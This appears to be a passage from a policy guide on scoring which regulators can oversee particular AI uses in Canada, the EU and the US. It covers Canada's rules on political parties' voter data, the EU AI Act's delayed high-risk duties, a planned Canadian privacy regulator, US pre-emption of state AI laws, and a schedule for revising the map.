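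The promised provisions came two weeks later in Bill C-25, the Strong and Free Elections Act, which became law on 18 June 2026. Under the *Canada Elections Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), a party's policy must now require security safeguards, notice to people whom a data breach puts at real risk of significant harm, and equivalent protection from any company that receives the data. It must also forbid the party to sell personal information, mislead people about why it collects the information, or publish it to cause harm. Existing parties had three months to file such a policy or face losing their registration.

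In *Still Not a Privacy Law*, law professor Michael Geist lists what C-25 leaves out. Parties do not need consent to collect information, and people have no right to see or correct what a party holds about them. The Privacy Commissioner has no role. The statute requires a party's policy to contain the new protections but does not impose them directly, so an investigator has to show that the party broke its own policy. C-25 left the exemption from provincial law unchanged.

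Enforcement is somewhat stronger than it was in March. Simard had told the senators that she could not compel testimony or documents without a judge's authorisation. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) allows a judge to order a witness to testify, preserve records and hand them over, but not to make such an order against the individual under investigation. C-25 as introduced raised the maximum penalty for breaking a privacy policy from $1,500 to $25,000 for a person and from $5,000 to $100,000 for an organisation, which is still modest for a party that raises tens of millions of dollars a year.

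Suppose that a federal party uses AI to predict how each voter in British Columbia leans and which message might move her. The scores for that one use changed within a few weeks:

| Date | Federal privacy commissioner | British Columbia's privacy commissioner | Commissioner of Canada Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | 0 | 2, under appeal | 0 |
| 1 April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 December 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

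The elections commissioner scores 1 because she may check only whether the party followed its own policy. If the policy allows profiling, she has nothing to examine, so the row is a gap for most voters.

A federal party's model could wrongly mark a voter in Surrey, British Columbia, as a firm opponent, and no volunteer would ever contact her. She could not demand to see the prediction, so she could hardly ask the party to correct it. If a provincial party did the same thing, she could complain to the provincial commissioner. She may not know that the rules differ. In a poll that four advocacy groups commissioned from Ipsos in April 2026, 70% of Canadians were unaware that federal parties do not follow the same privacy laws as other organisations, according to FIPA's *Submission to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* (2026).

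AI makes this gap more serious because a model can infer things that the voter never told anyone. Sara Bannerman, who studies communication policy at McMaster University, told the senators that parties use many data companies, some foreign, that infer people's political views and economic circumstances. Federal parties are also largely exempt from the national telemarketing rules and the anti-spam law, according to slides by political scientist Colin Bennett (2026).

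The data companies may be easier to examine than the parties. The C-4 exemption shields a company acting on a party's behalf from provincial law, but it does not mention PIPEDA. In 2019 the federal and British Columbia commissioners found that AggregateIQ, a company in Victoria that built election software, had broken Canadian privacy laws. The federal commissioner might therefore have power over a company that profiles voters for a federal party, and that cell should be marked "untested".

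C-25 closed one AI gap in elections. BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* (2026) explains that the older law punished people who falsely claimed to be a candidate, but not people who made a video in which a candidate appeared to say things she never said. It is now illegal to make or distribute such a fake to mislead people, with a defence for parody and satire. The law is in force and a named body is responsible for it, so the remaining evidence to look for is a first case.

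A score of 2 for British Columbia's commissioner was correct on 1 March 2026, but Parliament has since changed the law retroactively, so anyone scoring that date today has to write 0. The list-maker should therefore keep old versions of the map instead of overwriting them, or nobody will be able to tell a mistake from a change in the law. A court ruling could change the score again, since two advocacy groups argued before the committee that the regime breaches the constitutional right to vote.

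### Enacted in the EU but not yet working

The EU has rules for AI that manages workers, ranks job applicants or marks students, but nobody can enforce them yet. Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

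The delay can exempt systems even after the start date, because a provider that lawfully sells one unit early can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties unless it significantly changes the design. For example, a warehouse in Rotterdam could buy a scoring tool in 2029 that is exempt because the provider first sold it in 2027. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The cell for high-risk duties therefore needs the date the system was first sold as well as the date of the law.

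Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Providers of older systems that generate images, sound or text had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable labels to the output (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

The national authorities are the weaker part. The Act required each of the 27 member countries to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. Denmark passed its law that May, Italy passed its law in September, and many other governments were later still. A total for all 27 means little without a definition of what counts, because a government may have announced an authority, proposed a law to give it powers, or passed that law. Only a passed law justifies a score above 0. Some countries will have several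 authorities, since financial, police and border uses stay with national bodies that specialise in them.

The quickest check is the Commission's public list of *single points of contact*, the one authority each country must name to handle questions about the Act. A country missing from the list has probably not finished appointing its authorities. If a country is listed, its national law still needs checking, because a contact point may answer letters but have no power to inspect anyone. The Act also requires countries to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. These reports provide the evidence for the third test in the table above.

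The delay does not leave the Rotterdam worker in a gap, because the data protection authority already scores 2 in her row. The delay would matter more for an AI system that handles no personal data, such as one that controls part of a water supply, for which the new Act adds duties that data protection law does not contain.

### A change of regulator

A gap can also open while one oversight body hands its work to another, as Bill C-36 would require in Canada. The Privacy Commissioner would keep oversight only of the federal government's handling of personal information, and private-sector privacy would go to the commission that Bill C-34 would create.

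The new body would have much stronger powers. According to Gowling WLG, its privacy commissioner could enter premises, summon witnesses, audit companies and propose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission could issue binding orders, and people harmed by a proven breach could sue. In the matrix, the bank teller in Toronto would still score 2 in the federal column, but the note "cannot issue orders" would be removed. The Ontario warehouse would stay at 0, since the bill keeps PIPEDA's limit on employees.

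The main dispute is about independence. The law firm Blakes points out that Parliament chooses the present commissioner, with the approval of both the Senate and the House, while the cabinet would appoint the new one. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objects on its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* that the Commission would report to the minister for AI, who is also trying to attract foreign investment in AI. The bill would also require the regulator to weigh economic growth, competition and innovation when it uses its powers.

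Supporters can fairly answer that a regulator that cannot make orders is of little use, however independent it is. Philippe Dufresne, the commissioner, told the senators studying C-4 that his lack of this power makes Canada unusual. But Parliament could give the power to his office, and the two earlier attempts at reform, in 2020 and 2022, would have left enforcement there. A better reason for the move is that one body could examine both how a chatbot treats its users and what it does with their data. How serious the independence objection proves will depend on details such as who can dismiss a member and who sets the budget. Such details can matter a great deal, as when the American consumer finance bureau withdrew its order against Google after a change of administration.

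None of this will happen soon. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the bill was still waiting for Parliament to return from its summer break. The bill also depends on C-34, which was still in committee in December. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports Geist's estimate that the new law would start in about 2030. The two earlier bills died before Parliament could pass them.

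The map should therefore name the Privacy Commissioner in the federal column until the new law applies. Until then, the list-maker should watch whether the commissioner's office loses staff and puts off long investigations as its private-sector role ends. The list-maker should also check who must finish the complaints still open at the handover under the bill's transitional rules. If a teller complains about WorkiQ a month before the handover and neither office has a duty to continue her case, her row will show a 2 even though nobody is working on it.

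### When federal law displaces state law in the United States

Pre-emption can end state oversight of many AI uses in one day. A federal statute may expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or a court may find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or that Congress meant to occupy the whole field. The state law may stay on the books, but the state agency can no longer enforce it.

Congress has come close to doing this for AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, though not general laws that also apply to AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them.

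An executive order cannot pre-empt state law by itself. As of December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts state AI laws generally, and none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. State cells therefore keep their scores for now. A court could still strike down an individual state law, for example because it burdens trade between states.

A ban like the one the House passed would affect some rows far more than others:

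| AI use | State score now | State score under such a ban | What would disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's handling of catastrophic risk, California | 1 | 0 | The whole state regime, with no federal body to replace it |
| A companion app, New York | 2 | 2 | The rule on responding to suicidal thoughts |
| A 14-person firm that ranks applicants, Illinois | 1 | 1 | The duty to tell applicants about the AI |

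If Congress banned state AI laws, the attorney general in New York and the human rights agency in Illinois would still have their general laws on consumers and discrimination. The California row would become a gap, because it rests on a law written only for AI. A list-maker can prepare by noting beside each state score whether it comes from general law or from an AI law, so that the scores to recheck after a ban are already marked.

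It also helps to check whether a pre-emption clause provides a federal replacement for the oversight it removes. When Congress removed self-insured health plans from state regulation in 1974, it put them under the Department of Labor. Bill C-4 removed federal parties from the jurisdiction of a provincial commissioner who could make orders and left them with an elections commissioner who can check a policy. The 2025 ban would have provided no federal replacement for the states.

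### When to revise the map

A full revision once a year is reasonable for a matrix of a hundred cells. It should include rereading each statute and writing to any body whose powers are marked "untested". A shorter check every three months should cover start dates, pending bills and appeals. Someone has to be responsible for these reviews, or each reader will assume that another office is doing them.

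Some of the dates are already known:

| Date | What changes | Rows to score again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws on large AI developers take effect | Frontier models |
| 3 January 2027 | A new US Congress begins, and unpassed federal bills lapse | None, but the list of pending bills starts again |
| May 2027 | The Canadian bank supervisor's guideline on model risk starts | AI in federally regulated banks |
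| Second half of 2027 | The European Commission is due to set up its database of high-risk systems | Any EU use that the database adds to the list |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties start for hiring, managing workers, schools and policing | All of these uses, in every member country |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties start for AI in regulated products | Products, and machinery under its separate law |
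| About 2030 | Canada's new privacy regulator may start work, if both bills pass | Every cell in the federal privacy column |

Other changes come without a date, and these should lead to an early revision:

- A bill would amend a statute that one of the cells relies on. The search has to be for the statute's name, not for words such as "privacy" or "AI" in the bill's title. C-4 was officially a bill about affordability, and it was before Parliament for nine months, so three quarterly checks could have caught it.
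- A court rules on a body's jurisdiction, or someone appeals such a ruling. The cell should say "under appeal" until the case ends.
- A body loses its quorum, its head or a large part of its budget.
- A body refuses a complaint that the map says it may examine. Either the score is wrong or the body has misread its own mandate, and the refusal letter should give the reason.
- An organisation crosses a threshold, or puts an existing system to a new purpose, as the hypothetical RCMP security team did with its face-matching software.
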